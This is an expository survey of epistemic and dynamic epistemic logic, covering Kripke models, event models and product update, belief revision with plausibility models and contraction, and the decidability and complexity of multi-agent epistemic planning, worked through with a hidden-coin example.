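# Planning and Strategy under Imperfect Information: What Epistemic Logic Adds and Where It Falls Short

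## Knowledge, possible worlds and games with hidden information

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents know and believe about the world and about each other's knowledge. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Agents that plan together, or against each other, rarely see the same things, so what each should do depends partly on what the others know. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office without her finding out. Classical planning methods can represent the goal of collecting the present, but not the goal of keeping her from knowing about it. Epistemic planning can represent both, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of knowledge to a desired one.

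The subject has roots in philosophy, distributed computing, automated planning and game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of knowledge began with a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds, as most logicians still do. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in a 1969 book on social conventions, and Robert Aumann and others gave their own definitions in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. In computer science, Halpern and Moses (1990) observed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that designers of network protocols already reasoned informally about what one processor knows about another, and they made that reasoning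 exact. Automated planning contributed the idea of an action as a precondition together with an effect, as in the classical planning language STRIPS, and game theory contributed models of players who must choose without seeing everything.

### The epistemic model

A coin lies under a cup. It shows heads, but neither agent a nor agent b has looked, and each knows that the other has not. An epistemic model (also called a Kripke model) of such a situation has three parts:

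- a non-empty set W of possible worlds,
- for each agent a relation R_a between worlds, where w R_a u means that in world w agent a cannot rule out world u,
- a valuation V, which fixes the basic facts that are true at each world.

The coin needs two worlds.

```
  [ w1: heads ] -------- a, b -------- [ w2: tails ]
     (actual)
```

The line means that neither a nor b can tell w1 from w2. Every world also has a link to itself for each agent, since nobody can rule out the world they are in. Drawings usually omit these loops.

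Formulas are true or false at a world. Let p stand for "the coin shows heads". Then p is true at w1 and false at w2, and "not" and "and" work as in ordinary logic. The formula K_a p, "agent a knows that p", has this truth clause:

K_a p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world u such that w R_a u.

At w1 agent a cannot rule out w2, where p is false. So K_a p is false at w1, although p is true there. Agent a does not know that the coin shows tails either, so a does not know whether p. The clause applies to any formula in place of p, including one that contains a knowledge operator. Agent a is ignorant about the coin at both worlds, and these are the only worlds b considers possible, so b knows that a does not know whether p.

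A model can need several worlds that agree on every fact. Suppose that b has looked and seen heads, and that a has looked too, but b did not notice. Both know p, and b does not know that a knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic logic models this pattern with three worlds: heads with a informed, heads with a uninformed, and tails. Agent b cannot tell the first two apart, and an uninformed a cannot tell the last two apart. If we merged the two heads worlds, a would lose its knowledge of p. (A fourth world, tails with a informed, would complete the story and change nothing in the argument.)

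A model can represent an outside observer's view or an agent's own. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guide to the input language for an international planning competition, specifies the view by marking certain worlds as designated. If only w1 is designated, the model represents the view of an outside observer who knows how the coin lies. If both worlds are designated, it represents a's own view, and a formula counts as true only if it holds at both. An agent planning for itself can use only its own view.

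### Group knowledge and modal depth

A group can know something in several senses. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines them as follows.

E p, read "everyone knows p", holds when each member of the group knows p. The group has distributed knowledge of p, written D p, when p is true at every world that no member can rule out. This is what the members would know if they pooled their information. Suppose a knows only that the hidden coin lies the same way up as a second coin in the next room, and b knows only that the second coin shows heads. Neither knows that the hidden coin shows heads, but they have distributed knowledge of it. In the original two-world model, pooling their information adds nothing because both agents are missing the same fact.

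Common knowledge, written C p, is the most demanding of these notions. It means that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. In the model, C p is true at w if p is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step follows the relation of some member of the group. In the coin model, it is common knowledge that neither agent knows how the coin lies. Common knowledge of p implies that everyone in the group knows p, which implies that any given member knows p, which in turn implies that the group has distributed knowledge of p. None of the converse implications holds in general.

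The muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analyse, shows that the difference between "everyone knows" and common knowledge affects what agents can do. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If k children are muddy, all answer "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy ones answer "yes" to the next.

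Suppose k = 2, with Alice and Bob muddy. Before the father speaks, both already know that someone is muddy, because each sees the other. But Alice cannot rule out that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows someone is muddy. After the announcement she knows that he does, and she can infer from his first "no" that he sees mud, which can only be hers. In general, k muddy children need k levels of "everyone knows that", and without the father they have k − 1. If he had told each child privately, with the others unaware, the information would not have helped them. Halpern and Moses show that no finite number of levels is enough for some tasks, such as coordinating an attack by two separated armies.

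Modal depth measures this nesting as the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another in a formula. K_a K_b p has depth 2, while "K_a p and K_b p" has depth 1, because neither operator is within the other's scope.

Depth of knowledge matters even in games where the players see every move. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a short game in which player a can stop at once and receive 1, or pass the move to b. Player b can stop, which gives each of them 2, or pass the move back. Player a can then take 4 and leave 1 for b. A rational b who knows that a is rational will stop. To pass at the start, player a must know both that b is rational and that b knows a is rational, which is knowledge of depth 2. Longer versions of the game need deeper knowledge, and game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality.

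### Knowledge and belief

Nothing so far restricts the relations R_a. Models of knowledge usually make each one an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into groups so that agent a cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. The resulting logic, S5, has three characteristic principles: what an agent knows is true, an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not.

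Belief can be false, so the usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces the truth principle with a weaker one, that an agent never believes a contradiction. It keeps the two principles about self-knowledge. In the model, each agent must consider at least one world possible, but not necessarily the actual one. Suppose a gets a poor glimpse of the coin and is convinced that it shows tails. Then a's only arrow from both w1 and w2 leads to w2. At w1, where the coin shows heads, a falsely believes that it shows tails.

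Philosophers dispute S5 as an account of human knowledge, above all its principle that agents always know what they do not know. S5 is easier to defend when knowledge comes from what an agent can observe. If a processor can read two of three variables, it cannot tell two states apart exactly when they agree on those two variables, and this relation between states is an equivalence relation, as S5 requires. Games with hidden cards have the same structure. S5 no longer fits when agents can be deceived or can fail to notice that anything happened.

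Both logics also make a larger idealisation, called logical omniscience, which is that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, anyone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows what day of the week July 26, 5018 falls on. Such a model therefore describes what agents could in principle conclude from their information, which may be much more than real agents do conclude.

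### Plans, policies and strategies

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. The father in Bolander's example starts with a four-step plan: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, and wrap it. If there are two post offices and he does not know which one has the present, a fixed sequence still works, but it has six steps and sends him to the second office even when he already has the present. A policy assigns an action to each situation, so he can go straight home if the first office had the present. When he sets out, he does not know which branch he will follow. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty and distinguishes it from run-time uncertainty, which remains when it is time to act.

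Sometimes a policy can reach a goal that no plan, or fixed sequence of actions, can. Suppose a can look under the cup or turn the coin over, and the goal is for a to know that the coin shows heads. Any plan turns the coin a fixed number of times, so the coin must end up showing tails from one of the two starting worlds. The policy "look, then turn the coin if it shows tails" succeeds from both.

A strategy also has to work against opponents. Suppose that b wants to stop a, and may turn the coin or leave it after each of a's moves. If a sees what b does, a still wins. It looks at the coin, and if the coin shows tails, it waits for b's move. If b turns the coin to heads, a sees this, and if b leaves it, a turns it. Now suppose that the cup goes back after every look and b makes its moves underneath, unseen by a. If the coin starts as tails, b can ensure that a finds tails at every look, and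 a can never be sure of the result when it turns the coin itself, so no strategy guarantees that a reaches the goal.

Bolander notes that some authors use "strategy" or "protocol" for what planners call a policy. The important difference between planning and playing a game is whether anyone is working against the agent. In *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019) treat planning as the special case of a game in which the other side does nothing.

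### Imperfect information and imperfect recall

In the last version of the coin game, player a has imperfect information, meaning that a cannot observe some facts about the current situation, including past moves. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players do not see the opponent's pieces, is a standard example. A strategy is useful to such a player only if it is uniform, which means it prescribes the same choice in situations the player cannot tell apart.

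Recall is a separate matter and concerns how much an agent remembers of its past observations. Under perfect recall, an agent remembers all of them. Halpern and Moses assume this by letting knowledge depend on everything an agent started with and has observed since. The muddy children need perfect recall because they are asked the same question each time and can answer differently only by remembering the earlier answers. At the other extreme, a memoryless strategy uses only the current observation.

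In a version of the coin example without b, the cup covers the coin again after each look, before a can act. With perfect recall, an agent that saw tails turns the coin and knows that it now shows heads. A memoryless strategy depends only on what a currently observes, which is a covered coin both before and after the look, so a must either look every time or turn the coin every time. An agent can also have perfect information but imperfect recall, like a draughts player who sees the whole board but has forgotten the earlier moves.

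### Measures of difficulty

Whether a plan or a winning strategy exists is a yes-or-no question, and computer scientists classify such questions by how fast the time or memory needed grows with the size of the input.

- P: an algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time, that is, within some fixed power of the input size.
- NP: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
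- Delta-2-P: polynomial time is enough for an algorithm that may also consult a solver for an NP problem, with each consultation counted as one step.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation runs.
- EXPTIME: the time needed is at most exponential in the input size.
- NEXP (or NEXPTIME): the counterpart of NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time.

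Each class contains the ones before it. P is known to differ from EXPTIME, and NP from NEXP, but whether P differs from NP is still open. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much time and memory are available. Particular cases of an undecidable problem may still be easy.

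An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a formula built from the operators K_a is true at a world of a given finite model. Deciding whether such a formula is true at some world of some S5 model is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, and EXPTIME-complete if formulas can also include common knowledge operators.

These labels depend on what counts as the input. With n parcels, each either at the post office or at home, there are at least 2^n states, but the action descriptions get no longer as parcels are added. A search that takes time proportional to the number of states is fast relative to the full list of states but exponential relative to the short description. Planning researchers measure against the description, whereas much work in logic measures against the list. According to Bolander, this is why one form of epistemic planning can count as tractable in the logic literature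 while ordinary STRIPS planning, which can express much less, counts as intractable.

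## How dynamic epistemic logic describes an action

An epistemic model describes a single moment. The coin model shows what a and b know before anyone looks under the cup, but it does not determine what they will know afterwards. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) adds a model of the action and an operation that combines it with the current epistemic model to produce a new one.

The simplest action is a public announcement. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, pictured it as a statement made in a conference room where every agent is present. The announcement deletes the worlds where the statement is false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Plaza considered only honest statements, so if agent a states p, the announcement deletes the worlds where K_a p is false. In the muddy children puzzle, the father's announcement deletes the world in which no child is muddy, and each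 round of "no" answers deletes more.

This works only if everyone hears the statement and everyone knows that everyone hears it. Plaza noted that to describe a communication, one has to specify what information each agent receives as well as the message. In one of the paper's puzzles, a man privately tells Mr. Sum the sum of two numbers and Mr. Product their product. If the man had said the sum aloud, Mr. Sum would have heard the same number, but would also have learned that Mr. Product knew it.

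In the late 1990s Baltag, Moss and Solecki, in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, extended the approach to many more actions, including private announcements and announcements that outsiders only suspect. They represented an action in the same way as a state of knowledge, since agents can be unsure what is happening just as they can be unsure what is true.

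### Event models and product update

An event model (some authors say "action model") has four parts:

- a non-empty finite set E of events,
- for each agent a relation Q_a between events, where e Q_a f means that when e happens, agent a cannot rule out that f is happening,
- for each event a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true at a world for e to happen there,
- for each event e and basic fact p a postcondition post(e, p), a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it.

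One event is designated as the one that actually happens. If post(e, p) is p, the event does not change p. For turning the coin over, post(e, p) is "not p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions* presents such factual change as an extension of the basic framework, in which events change only what agents know.

Product update combines an epistemic model (W, R, V) with an event model. The new model has these worlds, relations and facts:

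- The worlds are all pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w.
- (w, e) R'_a (u, f) if and only if w R_a u and e Q_a f.
- p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e, p) is true at w.

The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the actual event. Under the rule for relations, agent a considers a pair possible after the action only if a considered the old world possible before it and considers the event possible. So if an agent could tell two worlds apart before the action, it can tell any world that results from one from any world that results from the other. Product update therefore builds in perfect recall.

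For an outside observer, an action is possible in a state exactly when the precondition of the actual event holds at the actual world. An agent planning from its own point of view may have several designated worlds and events. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, require that at least one designated event can happen at each designated world, so that the agent never plans an action that might turn out to be impossible.

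### Three updates of the coin model

The starting model has two worlds, w1 (heads, actual) and w2 (tails), and neither agent can tell them apart.

Suppose agent a looks under the cup while agent b watches a but cannot see the coin. The event model has two events. In h, a sees heads, with precondition p. In t, a sees tails, with precondition "not p". Agent a can tell h from t, but b cannot. The actual event is h. Of the four world-event pairs, the update removes (w1, t) and (w2, h) because their preconditions fail.

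```
worlds:   (w1, h) heads, actual      (w2, t) tails
a:        each world to itself only
b:        each world to both worlds
```

Now a knows that the coin shows heads, and b still does not. At both worlds, a knows how the coin lies, so b knows that a knows whether it shows heads. This is common knowledge, although nobody has said anything. Such actions are often called semi-private, because b sees that a is learning something but not what.

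The next example returns to the starting model, but now a looks in secret while b takes it for granted that nothing is happening. Event s, in which a sees heads, has precondition p, and event n, in which nothing happens, has a precondition that is always true. Agent a can tell the two events apart. For b, the only arrow from either event leads to n.

```
worlds:   (w1, s) heads, actual      (w1, n) heads      (w2, n) tails
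a:        (w1, s) to itself only
          (w1, n) and (w2, n) each to both (w1, n) and (w2, n)
b:        every world to both (w1, n) and (w2, n)
```

A third event, in which agent a secretly sees tails, would add a world that cannot be reached from the actual one by any chain of arrows. Herzig (2018), in *Dynamic epistemic logics*, computes an update with this same structure for a private announcement to one of two agents.

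Agent a now knows that the coin shows heads. Agent b considers only the two n-worlds possible, and a is ignorant in both, so b believes that a does not know which side the coin shows. This belief is false, because b's arrows no longer lead to the actual world. From here on, B_b, for belief, replaces K_b in such cases, with the same truth clause.

The third update starts from the result of the open peek, and a announces, "I know it is heads." The event model has a single event, written "!", with precondition K_a p and a loop for each agent. K_a p is true at (w1, h) and false at (w2, t).

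```
worlds:   ((w1, h), !) heads, actual
a, b:     the world to itself
```

It is now common knowledge that the coin shows heads. Plaza's deletion of worlds is thus the special case of product update in which the event model has one event, whose postconditions change nothing. Agent a could not honestly have made this announcement in the starting model, because K_a p is false at both worlds there.

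### Public, private and propositional actions

All three updates apply the same operation to different event models. The models for the two kinds of peek differ mainly in b's arrows. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) gives an example of a case between these two, in which Anne may or may not read a letter and Bob cannot tell which. With the coin, the three events are "a does not look", "a sees heads" and "a sees tails", and b cannot tell any of them apart. The updated model has four worlds. In it, b has no false belief but no longer knows whether a knows how the coin lies.

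Maubert and colleagues define the types of action that most results about planning depend on. An action is public if each event's only arrow, for every agent, is to itself. A public announcement is a public action that changes no facts. In a propositional action, the preconditions and postconditions concern only basic facts, not anyone's knowledge. These types overlap, as the examples show.

| Action | Public? | Propositional? | Could b be misled? | Worlds before and after |
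|---|---|---|---|---|
| a peeks while b watches | no | yes | no | 2, 2 |
| a may have peeked, and b cannot tell | no | yes | no | 2, 4 |
| a peeks in secret | no | yes | yes | 2, 3 |
| Someone turns the coin in full view, without lifting the cup | yes | yes | no | 2, 2 |
| After the open peek, a announces "I know it is heads" | yes | no | no | 2, 1 |

Public announcements can only remove worlds, while other actions can add them, and a long series of updates can go on enlarging the model.

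Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi note that if all the relations in both models are equivalence relations, as S5 requires, so are the relations in the updated model. Such actions can leave agents ignorant but never mistaken. The secret peek breaks this condition because b has an arrow from s to n but none from n to s.

### What an update implies about knowledge of knowledge

An event model fixes not only what each agent learns but also what each agent believes about what the others learn, and so on to any depth. The axiom that governs this, called a reduction axiom, reads in words as follows:

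If event e can happen, then agent a knows φ after e if and only if a already knows, for every event f with e Q_a f, that φ would be true after f.

In the open peek, let φ be "a knows how the coin lies". Agent b cannot tell h from t, so b will know φ after h if b knows beforehand that φ would hold after h and that it would hold after t. Agent b knows both. In the secret peek, b's only arrow from s leads to n, so b's later beliefs depend entirely on what b expects to be true if nothing happens.

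Repeatedly applying reduction axioms translates any formula about the effects of actions into an ordinary epistemic formula about the present. Plaza proved this for public announcements, and it holds for event models too. Epistemic logic can therefore express anything that DEL can express about a single model, though DEL is often briefer. This brevity can make reasoning harder. According to Herzig, deciding whether some model satisfies a formula is no harder with public announcements than in the underlying epistemic logic, but event models raise the complexity from PSPACE to NEXPTIME-complete when the relations are unrestricted.

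Some true statements become false when an agent announces them. Suppose that after the open peek, a says to b, "It is heads and you don't know it." This is true when a says it, but b then knows that the coin shows heads, so the statement becomes false. Plaza gives a similar example with three worlds, in which agent 1 announces that it knows that agent 2 does not know whether p. The announcement leaves a single world, where agent 2 knows p. So an agent cannot always bring about a state of knowledge by announcing it, and the order of two announcements can matter.

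### When a false belief meets the truth

Bolander and Andersen apply event models to the Sally-Ann test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that others can have different beliefs. A marble is in Sally's basket. Sally leaves the room, and Ann moves the marble to a box while a child watches. Their event model has two events, "Ann leaves the marble" and "Ann moves it", which Sally cannot tell apart. In the updated model, the child knows that Sally does not know where the marble is. Children under four typically conclude instead that Sally knows it is in the box.

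Their model uses equivalence relations, so Sally ends up unsure where the marble is. It is more natural to say that she falsely believes it is still in the basket. An event model can also produce this false belief, if Sally's only arrow from "Ann moves it" leads to "Ann leaves it". DEL can therefore easily give agents false beliefs, but it has difficulty when an agent receives evidence against one.

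After the secret peek, b believes that a does not know how the coin lies. Suppose a now announces publicly, "I know it is heads." The precondition K_a p is true at (w1, s) but false at (w1, n) and (w2, n), where a does not know how the coin lies. Product update therefore keeps only one world, ((w1, s), !). But b's arrows from (w1, s) led only to the two worlds that were removed, so b now has no accessible world. Since b believes φ whenever φ is true at every world accessible to b, b now believes every φ, including both that the coin shows heads and that it shows tails.

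The collapse occurs because agent a's statement is about a's own knowledge, which b was mistaken about. If b had heard only "It is heads" from an impartial source, with p itself as the precondition, (w1, n) would have survived. Agent b would then have believed that the coin shows heads and been wrong only about when a found out.

It would also mislead a planner. If the goal is that b believes the coin shows tails, telling b the truth achieves it. To prevent this, the goal formula would also have to state that b's beliefs are consistent.

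The failure does not require several agents. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) describes Alice, who believes she locked her office door. Bob tells her it was open, and she trusts him. If we model his statement as a public announcement, she too ends up believing everything.

Herzig traces the problem to the logic of belief, KD45, which requires every agent to consider at least one world possible, a property that product update does not preserve. One response is to drop the requirement, but then the logic allows contradictory beliefs and leaves out the effort that real agents make to restore consistency. Another, which Herzig and colleagues worked out in 2012, is to treat any update that would break the requirement as impossible. Herzig himself finds this intuitively unsatisfactory. In the coin example, it would make a's speaking impossible even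 though nothing prevents a from speaking.

The trouble cannot arise with equivalence relations, because each agent always considers the actual world possible. If b had been unable to tell whether a had looked, the announcement would have left only one of the four worlds, and b would have had an arrow to it. Agent b would then have learned both that the coin shows heads and that a had looked. This suggests that b needs to regard a secret peek as unlikely, without ruling it out.

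### Plausibility models

A plausibility model represents this difference. Each agent ranks the worlds that it cannot tell apart from most to least plausible, and believes whatever is true at all the most plausible ones. The best-known version is the work of Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. Events have rankings too, and an update combines the rankings by a rule that gives priority to the event:

(w, e) is at least as plausible as (u, f) if e is strictly more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and w is at least as plausible as u.

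In the secret peek, b now finds n more plausible than s but does not rule out s. After the update, b ranks the two n-worlds above (w1, s), and so still believes that a does not know which side of the coin is up. When a says, "I know it is heads", the announcement removes the n-worlds as before, but this time (w1, s) remains in b's ranking and becomes the most plausible world. Agent b then believes, without contradiction, that the coin shows heads and that a knows it.

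The same method covers information that an agent trusts but does not treat as certain. A "hard" update deletes worlds, while a "soft" one only moves some of them up the ranking. If Alice treats Bob's statement as soft information, she comes to believe that the door was open but still considers it possible that it was closed.

Herzig was not convinced that this settles the matter. In many applications it is unclear where the rankings would come from, and repeated revision makes the models ever more complex. Baltag and Smets also rely on a notion of "safe" belief, which no true information would overturn, and Herzig asks how an autonomous agent could tell its safe beliefs from the others. In 2018 Herzig concluded that DEL had no suitable account of belief revision for several agents. Two studies from 2026 make progress on parts of the problem.

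### Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite

Suppose Bob says only that Alice's door might be open. She ought to stop believing that it is closed, without coming to believe that it is open. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility event model produces this change. Alice starts by ranking one "closed" world above one "open" world, and must end up ranking them equally. If the events attached to these worlds are equally plausible, "closed" keeps its place above "open". If the event attached to "open" is strictly more plausible, "open" moves above "closed". Adding more events does not help, because each copy of the "open" world would need a strictly more plausible copy above it, and the definition of a plausibility ranking forbids such an endless chain.

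Their alternative, called contraction, works on ordinary epistemic models. When an announcement states that φ might be false, each agent that believed φ adds every world where φ is false to the worlds it considers possible. The other agents change nothing. Belardinelli and Zhang give a complete set of axioms for this operation and show that it removes any belief about basic facts, as long as the model contains a world where the belief is false. It can fail to remove beliefs about beliefs. For example, if Bob tells Alice that she might have a false belief about the door, she suspends judgement and so becomes convinced that she has no false belief about it.

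Adding every such world can also remove too many beliefs. For example, Alice may believe there is a department meeting in the afternoon. If some of the new "door open" worlds have no meeting, she loses that belief too. A more general version of DEL in the same study avoids this by giving each agent a second relation between events, for possibilities that an event introduces regardless of what the agent believed before. This version can also fix the problem in the coin example. If b's second relation links a's announcement to itself, b acquires an arrow to the one surviving world and believes that the coin shows heads.

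The general version has its own defect, since an agent that knew all its beliefs before an update may be unsure of them afterwards. Belardinelli and Zhang leave open which event models prevent this. They also leave for future work a full revision operator, which would first give up an old belief and then add the new one.

### Standards for revision with several agents

Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, ask what conditions any good method of belief revision should meet. For a single agent, the usual answer is the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. These require, for example, that the agent believe the new information afterwards and that its beliefs be consistent if the new information is. Thielscher and Son restate the postulates for an epistemic model with many agents,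 one of whom acquires a new belief about the facts. They add that this change must not make any other agent's beliefs inconsistent.

They prove that at least one method meets all the restated AGM postulates. If the new belief is compatible with what agent a already believes, the method deletes the worlds that a should no longer consider possible. Otherwise it discards the whole model, starts again from one in which no agent believes anything except logical truths, and adds the new belief. This shows that the postulates are consistent, but the method is too drastic to use, because when a changes its mind about one fact, agent b loses every factual belief it had. The method also fails two of the further postulates that Thielscher and Son adapt for repeated revision.

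They then construct two gentler methods from event models. When a's worlds conflict with the new information, these methods change the relevant fact in each of a's worlds and alter as little else as possible. Thielscher and Son state that the simpler method satisfies every postulate, including those for repeated revision, but this cannot be true in general. Suppose a believes only that two coins lie the same way up, and then learns that the first shows heads. Because a did not believe that the first showed tails, a postulate called Vacuity requires a to conclude that the second also shows heads. But the method takes the world where both coins show tails and turns over only the first, which leaves a world where the coins differ. So a does not draw the conclusion, and also loses its original belief. The other method avoids this problem by deleting worlds when a is only unsure, but it meets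 some of the postulates for repeated revision only under extra conditions.

A method that met all these postulates would still not settle the coin example, because the postulates cover only new beliefs about basic facts, and b has to revise a belief about what a knows. Thielscher and Son leave such higher-order beliefs for later work, arguing that any particular rule for them is harder to justify.

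### What the modeller has to supply

DEL computes the consequences of an action from an event model that the modeller has to supply. The modeller lists the possible events, their preconditions and their effects, and decides for each agent which events that agent cannot rule out. For example, the phrase "a looks under the cup" does not specify whether b notices, so the modeller has to decide. With plausibility models, the modeller also has to rank the worlds and events for every agent.

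The relations have to record who observes whom, and who is aware of it. In the open peek, it is common knowledge that b is watching, and two events are enough. If b instead watches in a mirror and a believes that nobody has noticed, the model needs five. Two are "a sees heads" and "a sees tails" with b watching, because b cannot tell which of them is happening. Two more are the same events without b watching, because a believes that one of these is happening. The fifth is "nothing happens", because a believes that b believes this. Thielscher and Son give this kind of complexity as the reason researchers have developed higher-level action languages, which generate event models from shorter descriptions.

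Postconditions are familiar from older work on planning. They handle the frame problem, which is how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged, because any fact without a stated change keeps its value. Herzig found no work in DEL on the related problems of stating all the conditions an action needs to succeed and deriving its indirect effects from general constraints on the world. Herzig also observed that a public announcement in DEL has no speaker and no communicative intention. The precondition K_a p in the coin example makes a's statement honest, but it does not represent why a chose to make it.

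## Epistemic plans and when one exists

Product update computes the result of a given action, whereas a planner has to find the actions. Bolander and Andersen define an epistemic planning task by three things:

- an initial epistemic state s0, which is an epistemic model with its designated worlds,
- a finite set A of actions, which are event models with their designated events,
- a goal formula φ, which may contain knowledge operators.

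A solution, or epistemic plan, is a finite sequence of actions a1, …, an from A such that each action is possible in the state where it is performed and φ is true in the final state. The final state is s0 ⊗ a1 ⊗ … ⊗ an, where ⊗ is product update. The plan existence problem is to decide whether a given task has a solution. A single planner composes the whole sequence, even if different agents perform the actions.

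Suppose the coin lies heads up under its cup, neither agent has looked, and the model represents an outside observer's view. The available actions are the open peek, in which a looks while b watches, and a's announcement "I know it is heads". The goal is K_b p, meaning that b knows the coin shows heads. Agent a can make the announcement only after the peek, so "peek, announce" is a solution.

Suppose the goal also requires that b not know that a knows. The task then has no solution, because b can learn about the coin only from an announcement that reveals a's knowledge.

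### Why a search may never end

A breadth-first search tries every plan of length one, then every plan of length two, and so on. The set of actions is finite, so each round ends, and the search finds a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search ends only if it runs out of new states. Bolander and Andersen therefore call the problem semi-decidable.

The planner merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas, an operation called bisimulation contraction, so that it can recognise a state it has seen before. In the coin task, the search reaches only three different states: before the peek, after it, and after the announcement. Further peeks and announcements change nothing, so checking these three states is enough to show that the second goal is unreachable.

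With a single agent whose knowledge follows S5, the number of states is finite. Worlds that the agent cannot tell apart merge into one if they agree on every basic fact, so m facts allow at most 2^m worlds in each set of worlds the agent cannot tell apart. With two agents, worlds that agree on every fact may still differ in what the agents know about each other, and these differences can arise at any depth of nested knowledge.

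In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) illustrate the consequence with the two armies problem. General a has decided to attack at dawn (fact d), and general b does not know it. They communicate through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any crossing. The two actions are sending the messenger from a to b and sending him back. In each case the messenger arrives, but the sender cannot rule out a capture. The goal is common knowledge of d. The diagrams show the state after zero, one and two deliveries, with the actual world on the left.

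```
none:   [d] --b-- [not d]
one:    [d] --a-- [d] --b-- [not d]
two:    [d] --b-- [d] --a-- [d] --b-- [not d]
```

After one delivery, b knows d, but a does not know that b knows it. After two, a knows that b knows d, but b does not know that a knows this. Every delivery adds a world to the chain, and the world where d is false always remains reachable, so d never becomes common knowledge. No plan can achieve that goal, but a search for one runs forever, because exactly one action is possible at each point and it always leads to a new state.

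Models can also grow when every message arrives. In an example by Bolander and Andersen, three colleagues, i, j and k, share a car, and i remembers leaving the lights on, which has drained the battery. At each step i can tell j that the lights are on, tell k, or turn them off. Neither j nor k can distinguish i telling the other from i turning off the lights. Suppose i tells j and then k. Agent k reasons that the lights must still be on, so i did not turn them off in the first step and must have told j. So k knows that j knows about the battery, but j does not know that k knows this. Each time i repeats the two steps, the nesting of knowledge becomes deeper.

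### How the difficulty depends on the actions

Whether an algorithm can always determine if a plan exists, and how much time or memory it needs, depends on the actions in the task. One result in the table comes from *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026), and Maubert and colleagues and Bolander report the others.

| Actions in the task | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|
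| Public announcements | NP-complete |
| Public actions | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional actions that change no facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional actions | decidable, with a time bound of n + 1 nested exponentials for a goal of depth n |
| Preconditions of depth 1, no change of facts | undecidable (Achilleos) |
| Preconditions of depth 1, propositional postconditions | undecidable |
| Any actions | undecidable |

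Public announcements are the easiest case because they only delete worlds. The planner can leave out any announcement that deletes nothing, so a task with 20 worlds never needs more than 19 announcements, and an algorithm can check a proposed plan in polynomial time.

Other public actions can change facts, but they never increase the number of worlds reachable from the actual one, because worlds that result from different events have no links between them. A planner can therefore store any such state in polynomial memory, although the plan may be exponentially long. STRIPS planning is the special case with a single world, and it is already PSPACE-complete.

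At the other extreme, Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that the general problem is undecidable for several agents. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. The epistemic model has one world for each non-blank cell of the tape, and the actions carry out the machine's steps. The goal is for the symbol for the halting state to appear at some world, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

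Published summaries disagree about some of the intermediate cases. For propositional actions that change no facts, *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019) lists EXPSPACE (exponential memory), an upper bound that Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015) proved in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*. This bound is correct, but the later PSPACE result is tighter.

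The disagreement about preconditions of depth 1 with propositional postconditions is more serious. Burigana and colleagues list this case as decidable in a table but treat it as undecidable in their introduction. For the table entry they cite *DEL-based epistemic planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020), which Achilleos cites for undecidability. Achilleos also proves that the problem is undecidable even when actions change no facts, so it must be undecidable when they can change them.

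### Why propositional actions remain decidable

The messenger's actions in the attack problem are propositional, since their preconditions concern only a's decision and the messenger's position. Unbounded growth is therefore compatible with decidability, because a goal of limited depth depends on only part of the model.

Suppose the goal has depth n. The reduction axioms let a planner translate "the goal will be true after this action" into a condition on the state before the action. If preconditions and postconditions mention only facts, the translation adds no knowledge operators, and the condition also has depth n. The planner can therefore treat two states as the same whenever they agree on all formulas of depth n or less.

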